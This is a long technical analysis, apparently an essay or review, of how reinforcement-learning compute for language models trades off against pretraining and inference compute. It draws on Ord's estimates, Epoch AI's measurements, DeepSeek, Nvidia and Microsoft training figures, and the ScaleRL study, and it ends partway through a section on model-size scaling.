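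Ord's 1.5 is close to the fourth row. That row is based on AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that wrote many candidate programs for each contest problem and submitted a few. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that a model with a tenth of the training compute could match AlphaCode by using about 30 times as much inference compute. When a program can check every candidate with little compute, as with formal proofs, sampling can replace far more training, but each tenfold reduction in training compute takes a 100-fold increase in inference compute.

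Villalobos and Atkinson decline to give one precise rate, because the techniques and tasks vary so much. Their rule of thumb is that a technique can save about a factor of ten in either training or inference compute in exchange for "somewhat more than" a factor of ten in the other. Epoch AI's own article drops the "somewhat more" for simplicity and trades a factor of ten for a factor of ten, which would make the slope ratio 2. Epoch AI's *2023 Impact Report* summarises the work as a gain worth one to two factors of ten in training compute for one to three in inference compute. The upper ends of those ranges give Ord's 1,000 for 100, and the lower ends give ten for ten.

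Ord gave a wider range in an earlier essay, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. Drawing on the same two works, he estimated that a tenfold increase in inference is worth between half an order of magnitude and a full order of magnitude of pretraining. That puts i between 1 and 2 and the slope ratio between 2 and 4, so matching a 100-fold increase in pretraining would take between a 10,000-fold and a 100-million-fold increase in RL. The later essay uses only the middle of this range.

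### Different kinds of inference

The calculation needs the rate missing from the table's empty row, because OpenAI's charts measure inference by the length of the chain of thought. In 2023, developers usually either asked a model to reason step by step or didn't, so Villalobos and Atkinson had no smooth curve from which to estimate that rate. The million-fold figure therefore combines a rate for repeated sampling with a rate for longer reasoning.

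That could matter a great deal, because voting over many answers helped o1 much less than longer reasoning did. On the odds scale, voting's gain per tenfold increase was about 0.4 times that of RL. If sampling were the common measure in both steps, a tenfold increase in pretraining would give about 0.6 times (1.45 × 0.4) the gain of a tenfold increase in RL, so the slope ratio would be 0.6 and RL would scale better than pretraining. This estimate isn't credible either, because voting is a crude way to use many answers, whereas AlphaCode could discard programs that failed the example tests. But the slope ratio calculated from the same published numbers is 3 or 0.6, depending on which kind of inference links them.

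More recent data on token use offer a better link. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares groups of models on GPQA Diamond. To score 70%, models in one group needed about 1.6 million inference tokens, while models with ten times the training compute needed 111,300. MIRI describes the gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the two counts differ by a factor of 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. With r at 2, the 1.16 figure gives a slope ratio of 2.3. The two groups may also differ in their RL and training data, so pretraining may not account for the whole gap.

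The estimate depends on whether inference is measured in tokens or FLOP. Villalobos and Atkinson note that the compute needed to run a model once grows roughly with the square root of its training compute. A model with a tenth of the training compute therefore uses about a third as many FLOP per token, and can generate 14 times as many tokens with only about 4.5 times as many FLOP. Ord's calculation needs the ratio of tokens, because OpenAI's chart shows a single model thinking for longer. The 1.45 for AlphaCode is in FLOP, and probably already includes the saving from the smaller network. Converting it to the equivalent increase in thinking by one model would raise it to about 1.95 and the slope ratio to 3.9. The million-fold figure could therefore be too low as well as too high.

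### How the result moves with its inputs

Because both rates are in the exponent, modest changes in either greatly change how many times RL compute must grow. The rows below vary the inference increase that matches 100 times as much pretraining. The columns vary r. Ord rounds it to 2, the o1 chart gives 1.8 without rounding, and it would be 1 if a better RL method doubled the slope.

| Inference matching 100-fold pretraining | RL increase, r = 2 | RL increase, r = 1.8 | RL increase, r = 1 |
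|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold (Epoch AI's simplification) | 10,000 | 4,000 | 100 |
| 225-fold (Jones) | 50,000 | 17,000 | 225 |
| 800-fold (AlphaCode) | 630,000 | 170,000 | 800 |
| 1,000-fold (Ord) | 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000-fold (cheap checking) | 100,000,000 | 16,000,000 | 10,000 |

Using the unrounded slope ratio r reduces the estimated RL increase from a million-fold to about 250,000-fold. Each change of 0.1 in r changes the estimate by a factor of about 1.6.

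Across the table, the slope ratio ranges only from 1 to 4, while the RL increase varies by a factor of a million. Under the simple logarithmic model, replacing Ord's estimate with Jones's raises the best RL share of a fixed budget only from 25% to 30%, even though their RL increases differ by a factor of 20. The million-fold figure matters more for forecasts that depend on how far RL compute can grow, such as Ord's forecast that cheap RL scaling would soon end.

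A direct measurement would avoid inference. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) dealt with a related problem in programs that learn by RL alone. The average reward in a game need not rise smoothly with compute, so its slope can be hard to interpret. They replaced the reward with what they call intrinsic performance, the least compute needed to reach that reward with any model in a family of different sizes.

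The same idea could apply to language models. A developer would find the least pretraining compute that reaches each score with RL held fixed, and the least RL compute that reaches it from a fixed base model. If going from 40% to 60% on a benchmark takes either 10 times as much pretraining compute or 100 times as much RL compute, the slope ratio over that interval is 2, whatever the shape of the score curve.

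### Why a constant inefficiency doesn't flatten the curve

Ord supports the million-fold figure by arguing on theoretical grounds that RL gives a model far less information per FLOP than pretraining does. In a companion essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he estimates that each pretraining token provides about 3 bits for most of training, where a bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. In RL, a pass-or-fail verdict provides at most 1 bit. If the attempt took 10,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, or about 30,000 times less than in pretraining. These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord adds that some bits are much more useful than others.

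A commenter on Ord's essay objected that this doesn't explain the difference in slope, because a constant inefficiency, however large, shifts RL's curve to the right without flattening it. A slope ratio of 3 requires RL's disadvantage to grow as training continues.

Ord agreed that the explanation didn't have quite the right shape, and said he meant the remark as a qualitative link between two large inefficiencies. The objection doesn't change the slopes on OpenAI's charts, but it removes a reason to expect them to continue. If a permanent feature of RL caused the poor slope, extending the line from a 10,000-fold to a million-fold increase would be fairly safe. Without such a cause, the slope may be a result of how OpenAI trained two models.

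The commenter suggested three reasons why RL might become less efficient as it goes on, one of which is rising accuracy. A verdict provides a full bit when the model succeeds half the time, but only 0.47 bits at a 90% success rate and 0.08 bits at 99%, because the result is more predictable. It isn't clear that this hurts RL more than pretraining, where the next token also becomes easier to predict. Developers can respond by giving the model harder problems.

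A mismatch between the training problems and the benchmark could have a similar effect. As the model adapts to the problems it practises on, it learns less from each further verdict that helps with other problems. The commenter thought that this was hurting RL at the time and that more and better problems would reduce the effect. Companies started with so little RL compute that increasing it was cheaper than writing new problems. Once RL compute is expensive, they have more reason to invest in the problems, which should move RL's slope closer to pretraining's.

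This is plausible, but it mixes two kinds of improvement. If a company increases RL compute tenfold and also doubles the quality of its problems, the resulting slope includes the gain from better problems. A fair comparison would also give pretraining better text. The slope for a fixed recipe could stay poor even while companies see good returns from scaling compute and data together. The o3 points on OpenAI's chart may already include some gains from better problems.

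The third reason, which clearly counts against RL, is that attempts get longer, so each verdict takes more compute. Overall, the commenter guessed that the slope ratio would be 1.5 to 2, and closer to 1 in some kinds of training, such as RL with attempts of fixed length. At 1.5, a 100-fold increase in pretraining would match a 1,000-fold increase in RL, and at 2, a 10,000-fold increase. The commenter had no new measurements to support this guess, but the effect of longer attempts can be calculated.

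### How much longer attempts explain

RL's slope against compute halves when attempts lengthen in proportion to the number of training steps. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew roughly that way, by about one token per step over some 8,000 steps, but their starting length of about 500 tokens makes the effect somewhat weaker than a half. After s steps, the answers are about 500 + 1.06s tokens long. With the same number of attempts at every step, the running total of tokens is proportional to

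500s + 0.53s²

The first term is what the run would have used if the answers had stayed at 500 tokens, and the second is the amount added as they grew longer. At 8,000 steps, the second term is more than eight times the first.

| Share of the run's compute used | Steps completed | Answer length |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 500 | about 1,000 tokens |
| 10% | about 2,200 | about 2,900 tokens |
| 100% | 8,000 | 9,000 tokens |

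The last 100-fold increase in compute allowed only 16 times as many steps, but would have allowed 100 times as many if answers had stayed the same length. If scores rise with the logarithm of the number of steps, the slope of scores against compute averaged about 60% of what it would have been at constant length. The local figure fell from 74% when the run had used 1% of its compute to 53% at the end. It would approach 50% in a longer run of the same kind.

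If OpenAI's models followed the same pattern, the growth in answer length would explain much of Ord's slope ratio. Removing it would reduce the ratio from 3 to about 1.8 over the range in the table, or to 1.5 in the limit, both within the commenter's guess. Longer answers also fit a difference in slope because the disadvantage they create grows during training. Ord agreed in the discussion that longer attempts could account for a large part of the effect. Whether they do for o1 and o3 depends on how those models' answers grew, which OpenAI hasn't published.

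Growth in answer length can't easily explain the whole slope ratio of 3. If length grows as the number of steps to the power q, compute grows as the number of steps to the power q + 1, and the slope falls by a factor of q + 1. Getting a ratio of 3 from length alone would need q = 2, so that doubling the number of steps makes answers four times as long. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's q was about 1. Attention adds to this, because each token takes more compute when more text precedes it, but the rest of the ratio would have to come from elsewhere, possibly from the doubtful 1.5 in the conversion between pretraining and inference. If pretraining and longer reasoning scale equally well, i is 1 instead of 1.5, the slope ratio is 2, and growth in length could explain all of it.

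The calculation also treats every step as equally useful apart from the logarithm, because it only counts steps. But a late step may teach the model more than an early one because its problems are harder, or less because the model already solves most of them.

### What controlling the length would change

A developer can cap the length of attempts or penalise long ones. If DeepSeek had stopped the growth in length at 2,000 tokens, the compute it used for 8,000 steps would have been enough for about 19,500. After length stopped growing, compute would have grown in proportion to the number of steps, and the slope would have moved back towards its constant-length value.

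With a cap on answer length, the model doesn't learn to use longer reasoning. Since much of a reasoning model's improvement comes from thinking for longer, a cap could improve the slope at a fixed answer length while lowering the best score the model can reach. A cap also uses up problems faster, since running 19,500 steps takes about 2.4 times as many problems as running 8,000, unless the developer repeats them. The commenter pointed out that a company with plenty of compute but few good problems has little reason to limit answer length. Most companies were probably in this position when RL was a small part of their budgets, but the reason to limit length becomes stronger as RL takes a larger share.

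Some tasks can't be shortened much. In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord guesses that an attempt at a software task that takes a person an hour or two might use a million tokens. Moving from 10,000-token problems to tasks like these means each verdict takes about 100 times as much compute. If developers lengthen tasks once and then stop, the RL curve shifts two orders of magnitude to the right and resumes its earlier slope. If they use each increase in compute to train on still longer tasks, the compute per verdict keeps rising, and the curve stays flatter for as long as they do so.

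## Epoch AI's measure of early reasoning models in pretraining compute

Ord's estimate relates reinforcement learning to pretraining through inference. In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI made a more direct comparison by estimating how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o, OpenAI's main non-reasoning model of 2024, would have needed to match o1. Their central estimate is about ten times as much, though individual results range from 1 to 100 times. This is the compute-equivalent gain from a whole stage of training, so converting it to an exchange rate also requires knowing how much compute that stage used.

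### From a score to an amount of compute

The term "compute-equivalent gain" comes from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), which used it to compare techniques that different teams had tested on different benchmarks. The method compares the scores of two models trained with the same compute C, only one of which uses the new technique. C′ is the estimated training compute that a model without the technique would need to reach the higher score, and the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. Both amounts refer to training runs that use their compute as efficiently as possible, because otherwise some of the gain could come from replacing a badly planned run.

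Ho and Berg estimate C′ by fitting an S-curve from pretraining compute to benchmark score for the non-reasoning models of one family, such as OpenAI's GPT series. They then find the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score, and divide it by the compute of the model they believe the reasoning model started from.

If the curve runs from 0% to 100%, the odds of a right answer grow as a power of compute, with the steepness γ as the exponent. The calculation then reduces to

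compute-equivalent gain = (odds after / odds before)^(1/γ)

Suppose, as an illustration, that a model's score rises from 50% to 75%, so its odds rise from 1 to 3. If the fitted curve has a steepness of 0.5, the gain is 3² = 9. The gain would be about 16 with a steepness of 0.4 and about 6 with a steepness of 0.6, so the estimate depends heavily on the fitted curve.

### The size of the gain

On GPQA Diamond, o1 at high reasoning effort had a gain of about 9 over GPT-4o. Ho and Berg repeated the calculation for o1-preview, o1 at medium effort and o3 at high effort, and on two maths benchmarks, MATH level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME. They also compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the October 2024 version, which Ord calls 3.6) with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at several limits on reasoning length. The Claude gains were broadly similar to OpenAI's.

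The gain depends heavily on the benchmark, even within one pair of models. With a limit of 64,000 thinking tokens, Claude 3.7's gain was four times as large on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's models gained more on Mock AIME than on MATH, while Claude gained more on MATH. Scores on a few benchmarks outside this calculation hardly improved.

Ho and Berg split Claude's gain about evenly between training and longer reasoning. Compute-equivalent gains multiply, so an even split of a tenfold gain is a factor of about 3.2 from each.

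The factor of 3.2 attributed to training still includes some gain from extra reasoning, since Claude 3.7's answers are two to three times as long as Claude 3.5's even with extended thinking off. Turning extended thinking on makes them another 10 to 20 times as long. If that increase gives a gain of 3.2, doubling or tripling the length should give a gain of between 1.3 and 1.7. With answers of equal length, training would then account for a gain of only about 1.8 to 2.4, which is closer to Ord's reading of the same two models.

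These figures also give a rough exchange rate between pretraining and longer chains of thought, which Villalobos and Atkinson's table lacks. A 10- to 20-fold increase in tokens matched half an order of magnitude of pretraining, so a full order of magnitude would take between 2 and 2.6 orders of magnitude of tokens, whereas Ord used 1.5. Combined with Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts, the new rate would raise the slope ratio from 3 to between 4 and 5. One pair of Claude models is weak evidence for such a change, but the comparison does involve the relevant kind of inference, longer chains of thought.

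### What the RL stages cost

Ho and Berg assume that the reasoning models used at most 20% more training compute than their non-reasoning counterparts. OpenAI hasn't published the amount. In May 2025, Josh You, also writing for Epoch AI, collected what was known about three models from other companies.

| Model | Estimated RL compute | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 6 × 10²³ FLOP | about 20% |
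| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | about 10²³ FLOP | under 1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | under 10²⁰ FLOP | under 0.01% |

The DeepSeek figure comes from Ege Erdil's calculation in Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*. Erdil multiplied 8,000 training steps by 1,024 questions per step, 64 attempts per question and 4,000 tokens per attempt to get about 2 trillion tokens. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, at 8 FLOP per parameter. Generation accounts for 4 of the 8 FLOP, twice the usual number, because DeepSeek's version of attention needs a lot of arithmetic. DeepSeek hadn't stated how many questions or attempts it used, so Erdil took both numbers from the company's earlier work and called them the largest source of uncertainty.

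Erdil's figures turned out to be much too high. DeepSeek later reported in its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that each step of the main RL run, which produced R1-Zero, trained on 32 questions with 16 attempts each. That is 512 attempts per step, where Erdil had assumed 65,536. Over 10,400 steps, the run made 5.3 million attempts, about a hundredth of Erdil's total. If the attempts averaged 5,000 tokens, the run took about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, or roughly 0.3% of pretraining compute. If they averaged 10,000 tokens, it took about 0.5%.

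The GPU-hours confirm that the estimate of 6 × 10²³ FLOP was too high. DeepSeek ran 512 GPUs for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. At the peak speed Erdil gives for these chips, they could have performed at most 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP in that time. The lower estimate implies a utilisation of about 1.5%, compared with 23% in pretraining. Erdil had thought even 5% unrealistically low for RL.

The figure of 3.75% of pretraining that Wolfe and *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) give for R1-Zero is therefore more than ten times the run's probable share of FLOP. DeepSeek used another 5,000 GPU-hours to create fine-tuning data and 41,000 to train R1 itself, bringing the total to 147,000. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on post-training, bases its statement that about 5% of R1's compute went into post-training on this total.

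DeepSeek's total comes to $294,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. This fits a January 2025 remark, quoted by Josh You, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every company was still spending little on RL and that raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. We can't infer from these figures what OpenAI spent on o1, which may have been a larger model with a less efficient recipe.

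*Llama-Nemotron* (2025) reports that Nvidia's reasoning RL took about 140,000 H100 GPU-hours. Assuming 30% utilisation, Josh You estimated that this was 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 0.4% of the 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, the model Nvidia started from. If utilisation was nearer to DeepSeek's, the RL share was at least ten times smaller.

The Microsoft figure is for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a slightly different model from Phi-4-reasoning. According to the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), Phi-4-reasoning had no RL at this stage, while Phi-4-reasoning-plus had 90 steps of RL, with 64 problems per step and 8 attempts per problem. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, that is about 460 million tokens and 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for a model of 14 billion parameters.

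### When another model has done the work

Nvidia and Microsoft could use so little RL because their models had already learned to reason by training on the output of other companies' models, a form of distillation. Before RL, Nvidia fine-tuned its model on solutions written mostly by DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft used solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini. A model trained this way learns to predict the reasoning traces token by token, as in pretraining, so it doesn't have to learn the methods through RL.

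Nvidia's results show how much had happened before RL began.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 405B | After fine-tuning on traces | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 74.6% | 80.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 60.4% | 72.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 43.4% | 66.4% | 76.0% |

Between 71% and 90% of the improvement came before the RL stage. Some of that came from Nvidia's changes to the network and a little further pretraining, but most of it probably came from the traces. Dividing the whole improvement by the RL compute would therefore credit RL with gains that came from DeepSeek's work.

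Nvidia's data include about 3.9 million samples with reasoning. At 6,000 tokens each, DeepSeek-R1 would have needed a few times 10²¹ FLOP to write them, not counting the ones Nvidia discarded. Most of the hidden compute went into making a teacher that could write the traces, including the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of DeepSeek's pretraining. How much of that to count toward Nvidia's model is an accounting choice, since one teacher can be used to train any number of students. In a later review for Epoch AI, Ho notes that published compute figures usually leave out the teacher, which makes distilled models look very efficient.

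The omission can produce absurd exchange rates. The RL stage of Phi-4-reasoning-plus raised its AIME 2025 score from 63.1% to 78.0%, which roughly doubles the odds. On a curve with a steepness of 0.5, that is about a fourfold compute-equivalent gain. Since the stage used less than 0.01% as much compute as pretraining, each RL FLOP would have been worth more than 30,000 pretraining FLOP. But the model had just been fine-tuned on 16 billion tokens, using about 30 times as much compute as the RL stage, and its answers became about 1.5 times as long during RL. Microsoft also found no further improvement after 90 steps, so more RL would not have kept producing gains at that rate.

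Nvidia found that fine-tuning its model to imitate DeepSeek-R1 could bring it close to DeepSeek-R1's performance but not past it. After RL, the model scored 76.0% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 71.5% for DeepSeek-R1. A company at the frontier has no better model to imitate, so the small amounts of RL compute that Nvidia and Microsoft used are weak evidence of how much o1 needed.

### From a gain to an average rate

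Ho and Berg don't convert their gain into a value per FLOP, but their figures allow a rough calculation. If training alone gave a gain of 3.2, it did the work of another 2.2 times the original pretraining compute. If it cost at most 20% of that compute, the average rate is at least

(3.2 − 1) / 0.2 = 11

so each FLOP of reasoning training did the work of at least 11 pretraining FLOP. Using the full tenfold gain would raise this to 45, but would also credit training with the effect of longer answers. Using the gain at equal length, 1.8 to 2.4, would lower it to between 4 and 7.

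In the simple logarithmic model, an average rate of 11 is compatible with any slope ratio k, including one that fits Ord's claim that RL scales much worse than pretraining. The model gives a gain of (R/R₀)^(1/k), so a gain of 3.2 could come from a small increase in RL compute over the starting point R₀ if the RL slope is steep, or from a large increase if it is shallow.

| Slope ratio k | Growth in RL compute since R₀ | Average rate | Marginal rate |
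|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2-fold | 11 | 5 |
| 2 | 10-fold | 11 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 32-fold | 11 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 316-fold | 11 | 1 |

With k = 3, the next RL FLOP gives the same gain as 1.7 pretraining FLOP, and the rate keeps falling. Raising RL from 20% to 200% of pretraining compute would give the same gain as multiplying pretraining by 2.15. The added RL compute would equal 1.8 times the original pretraining compute, while the same gain from pretraining would take an additional 1.15 times, so each added RL FLOP would replace about 0.64 pretraining FLOP on average. RL can therefore have been much more efficient than pretraining up to 20%, yet less efficient on average between 20% and 200%.

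The 20% figure is probably far too high for these early models. If k were 3 and RL had reached 20% of pretraining compute, R₀ would be about 0.6% of pretraining compute. But R1-Zero's whole run used roughly half that share, and it raised the model's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%. If o1's reasoning training used 0.3% as much compute as pretraining and gave the same gain of 3.2, the average rate would be about 700, and the marginal rate with k = 3 would be about 110. The estimate of 11 is therefore a safe lower limit on the average rate if the gain is right, but it could be too low by a factor of 60 or more.

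A better estimate needs both the gain and the RL compute for the same model, and the public data don't supply both. OpenAI has released enough non-reasoning models to fit a curve but won't say how much compute it used for RL. DeepSeek has published its RL compute, but Ho and Berg found too few DeepSeek models to fit a curve. They also point out that DeepSeek-V3 had learned partly from an earlier version of R1, so comparing V3 with R1 would miss some of the gain from reasoning training.

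Comparing two models trained with different amounts of RL could in principle give the slope. OpenAI scaled up RL tenfold between o1 and o3, and Ho and Berg estimated both models' gains over GPT-4o. If the two models had the same base and reasoned at the same length, the ratio of o3's gain to o1's would be 10^(1/k), where k is the slope ratio. That is 10 if k is 1 and about 2.2 if k is 3. However, it isn't safe to assume either that o1 and o3 had the same base or that they reasoned at the same length.

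Average rates also vary widely with the benchmark. Davidson and colleagues estimated that training InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, on human examples and ratings produced a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions and used about 0.3% of the model's training compute. That is over a million pretraining FLOP per FLOP of this extra training. The same training gave no gain on many other language tasks. Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark doesn't make a technique as useful overall as five times the training compute, because pretraining tends to improve many skills together.

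### How far to trust the tenfold figure

Ho and Berg acknowledge problems with their method, including uncertainty about which base model each reasoning model was built on. OpenAI hasn't confirmed that o1 came from GPT-4o, and Ho and Berg consider it very possible that o3 came from GPT-4.1. For Claude, they rely on Anthropic's description of 3.7 without extended thinking as an upgraded version of 3.5. If the actual base model was better than the one they assumed, the measured gain would be too large. The gain also depends on which version of the base model they use. Their opening comparison uses the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released two months after o1-preview.

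The curves are based on very few data points. Qwen, Grok and DeepSeek had too few models with usable data, Meta's Llama family had no clear reasoning model, and Google's Gemini had no compute estimates. That leaves one good family and one doubtful one. Small test sets also add noise. Microsoft's team found that one distilled model's score on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 ranged from 30% to 70% over 50 runs. On a curve with a steepness of 0.5, those two scores correspond to a 30-fold difference in compute. Averaging many runs removes most of this noise, but errors also matter more near the top of the scale, where going from 95% to 97% corresponds to a nearly threefold increase in compute on the same curve.

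Better pretraining methods also distort the fit, probably making it underestimate the gain. Newer GPT models had more compute than older ones, but they also had better data and algorithms. The fitted curve attributes the whole improvement to compute, so it is too steep. Suppose methods became three times as efficient while compute grew tenfold. Scores would then have risen as much as they would from a 30-fold increase in compute with unchanged methods, so a measured gain of 10 should be 30. The size of this correction is hard to determine, but it could easily be this large, since Ho's later review estimates that pretraining efficiency improves several-fold per year.

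For the strongest reasoning models, the curve has to extend past every non-reasoning model in the family. Ho and Berg accept that a very large gain may correspond to an impossible training run, because there isn't enough text for a run many orders of magnitude larger than today's largest. The extended curve also assumes that more pretraining alone would keep raising the score. If non-reasoning models leveled off at 60% on Mock AIME however much pretraining they received, the compute-equivalent gain of a reasoning model that scored 80% would be undefined.

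The gain may also depend on the size of the base model. Ho's review describes experiments in which one network design's advantage over an older one grew from 6-fold to 26-fold as training compute increased 30-fold. It also suggests that reasoning training would probably not have helped a model as weak as GPT-2. The gain, estimated at tenfold for models of GPT-4o's class, could therefore be larger for a stronger base model, which would make each RL FLOP worth more pretraining compute. The review still lists tenfold as the figure for reasoning models, and adds that too few companies publish their post-training compute to work out a trend.

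## Open studies of how performance grows with RL compute

OpenAI's charts show RL gains for two models whose training methods it hasn't disclosed. Academic groups and Meta have since published curves for other models, most with a full description of the training recipe. The largest open study is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, by researchers from Meta and several universities. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to repeat one kind of RL run while changing one part of the recipe each time. They call their final recipe ScaleRL.

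### The curve and its three parameters

The ScaleRL team trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 maths problems and set aside another 1,000 from the same collection for testing. Every 100 steps, the model made 16 attempts at each test problem. The share of right attempts, or pass rate, followed the same kind of S-curve that describes benchmark scores:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

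Here C is GPU-hours of RL, R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at the halfway point and B is the steepness. Going from 10% to 90% of the gain takes 81^(1/B) times as much compute, which is about tenfold for the standard ScaleRL run, where B is 1.92. When the team trained on maths and code together, B was 1.09 for the code problems, so the same increase took about 56 times as much compute.

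The curve is steepest at the midpoint, when the model has made half of its gain. The slope there is 2.3 × B × ½ × ½ times the rise from start to ceiling, so

steepest gain per tenfold increase ≈ 0.58 × B × (A − R₀)

With B at 1.92, the steepest slope per tenfold increase in compute is about 1.1 times the whole rise from start to ceiling. A run that started 15 points below its ceiling would briefly match the 16.5 points per tenfold increase on OpenAI's o1 chart. But it would make most of its gain within a single tenfold increase, whereas o1's accuracy kept rising over a 100-fold range. One possible reason is that the ScaleRL formula describes a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, while OpenAI may have added harder problems as it scaled up.

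### How well early results predicted later ones

For the longest run, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and continued training to 100,000. The early fit put the ceiling at 64.5%, and a fit to the whole run put it at 65.5%. The difference is within the 2-point margin that the team estimated by repeating a shorter run three times.

This is a good result, but the test wasn't very demanding. According to the fitted curve, the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and would reach 98% at 100,000. If the total gain was 30 points, the second half of the run added only about 1.4 points. Predicting the ceiling from the steep middle of the curve would be more useful and much harder.

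The predicted ceiling also depends on the choice of formula. A power law fitted to the same data, from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, predicted a ceiling of 100%. Excluding data from before 5,000 GPU-hours lowered that to 74%, still much too high, while the S-curve's estimate stayed at 64.5%. The team excluded the first 1,500 GPU-hours from its S-curve fits because early training is often unstable and doesn't follow the later trend.

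Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025) notes that a model often makes about 80% of its gain in the first few steps of RL, and describes these fits mainly as a way to choose which recipe to use for a long run. This is a more modest use than that of pretraining scaling laws, which developers use to choose a model's size and the amount of text to train it on.

### What raises the ceiling and what only speeds things up

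Some of the largest effects came from details that seem minor. The programs that generate attempts and the programs that train on them calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and RL is very sensitive to the mismatch. Using higher numerical precision in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in an early version of the recipe. If that model started at 35%, its total rise grew from 17 points to 26, which makes the steepest slope about 50% larger at the same B.

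The update formula also affected the ceiling. GRPO and its variant DAPO can drop a token from the update if its probability has changed too much since the model generated it. A newer method, CISPO, keeps the token but limits its weight. Replacing DAPO with CISPO raised the ceiling by a large margin, and DAPO's ceiling was sensitive to the cut-off for dropping tokens.

The longer runs show how a change can raise the ceiling and slow the approach to it.

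| Run | Ceiling A | C_mid in GPU-hours | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL, 8B model | 61.0% | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Attempts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 64.5% | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| 2,048 attempts per update instead of 768 | 64.5% | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| 8 attempts per problem instead of 16 | 58.5% | 2,542 | 2.44 |
| Larger model, Llama 4 Scout | 71.0% | 4,242 | 1.65 |

Allowing longer attempts raised the ceiling by 3.5 points but more than quadrupled the compute needed to reach the midpoint, which is direct evidence that capping answer length involves a trade-off. Larger batches had a similar effect. With a starting pass rate of 35%, the large-batch run would overtake the standard one only after about 35,000 GPU-hours, so a team with 10,000 GPU-hours would have picked the standard batch size, which is the wrong choice for a long run.

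Which ingredients matter in general is less clear. Starting from the finished recipe, the team reverted one choice at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. All the ceilings were within the 2-point margin, even without the higher precision or CISPO. The versions differed in speed, with a B of 2.01 for CISPO and 1.77 for DAPO. A choice that raises the ceiling of a weak recipe may therefore affect only the speed of a strong one. The team still recommends keeping the higher precision because it improved results on the larger model.

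PipelineRL is a system that sends updated parameters to the generating chips while they are still producing text. According to an appendix to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, it raises the performance ceiling, but the paper's conference slides list it as a gain in training efficiency. The runs with one design choice reverted support the slides. Part of the efficiency gain comes from engineering rather than learning, because compute is measured in GPU-hours and PipelineRL leaves fewer chips idle.

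OpenAI's charts don't separate these influences. The slope of 16.5 points per tenfold increase combines an exponent, a starting score and a ceiling, and all three depend on the recipe OpenAI used in 2024. Another company, or OpenAI a year later, could get a quite different slope on the same exam.

### How much RL a larger base model saves

Llama 4 Scout is a mixture-of-experts model from Meta that uses 17 billion parameters for each token. With the ScaleRL recipe, it passed the 8B model's performance using a sixth of the RL compute. The performance a developer gets from a given amount of RL compute therefore depends on the base model, and thus on pretraining.

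The factor of six applies to one level of performance, but the fitted curves also give the compute needed to reach other scores. The table assumes both models started at a pass rate of 35%. Starting at 20% would raise the entries by a quarter to two-fifths but hardly change the ratios between them.

| Pass rate to reach | 8B, standard run | 8B, large batches | Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 4,800 GPU-hours | 17,000 | 4,900 |
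| 60% | 14,000 | 30,000 | 7,000 |
| 63% | never | 61,000 | 9,100 |
| 70% | never | never | 37,000 |

Scout needs as many GPU-hours as the standard 8B run to reach 55%, and about half as many to reach 60%. The 60% comparison is imprecise because that score is within the margin of error of the 8B model's ceiling. To reach 63%, Scout needs about a seventh as many GPU-hours as the large-batch run. By these fits, no amount of RL on the 8B model is enough to get beyond 64.5%. The amount of RL compute a better base model saves therefore depends on the target score, and ranges from none to unlimited.

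Scout also uses more compute per token, so at equal GPU-hours it has probably learned from fewer attempts. It probably started with a higher pass rate than the 8B model, and if so, it would need somewhat less compute than the table shows.

### How learning efficiency changes with model size

In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, all with the same architecture, on about 50,000 maths problems ordered from easy to hard. They then measured the error rate on 500 held-out problems. For the version published in July 2026, they added models of 32 and 72 billion parameters and repeated the experiment on Llama 3.

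For each model, the error rate L fell roughly as a power law in RL compute C:

log L = −e(N) × log C + E(N)

N is the number of parameters and E(N) is a constant for each model. The exponent e(N), which Tan and colleagues call learning efficiency, grows with size and then levels off:

e(N) = K / (1 + N₀/N)

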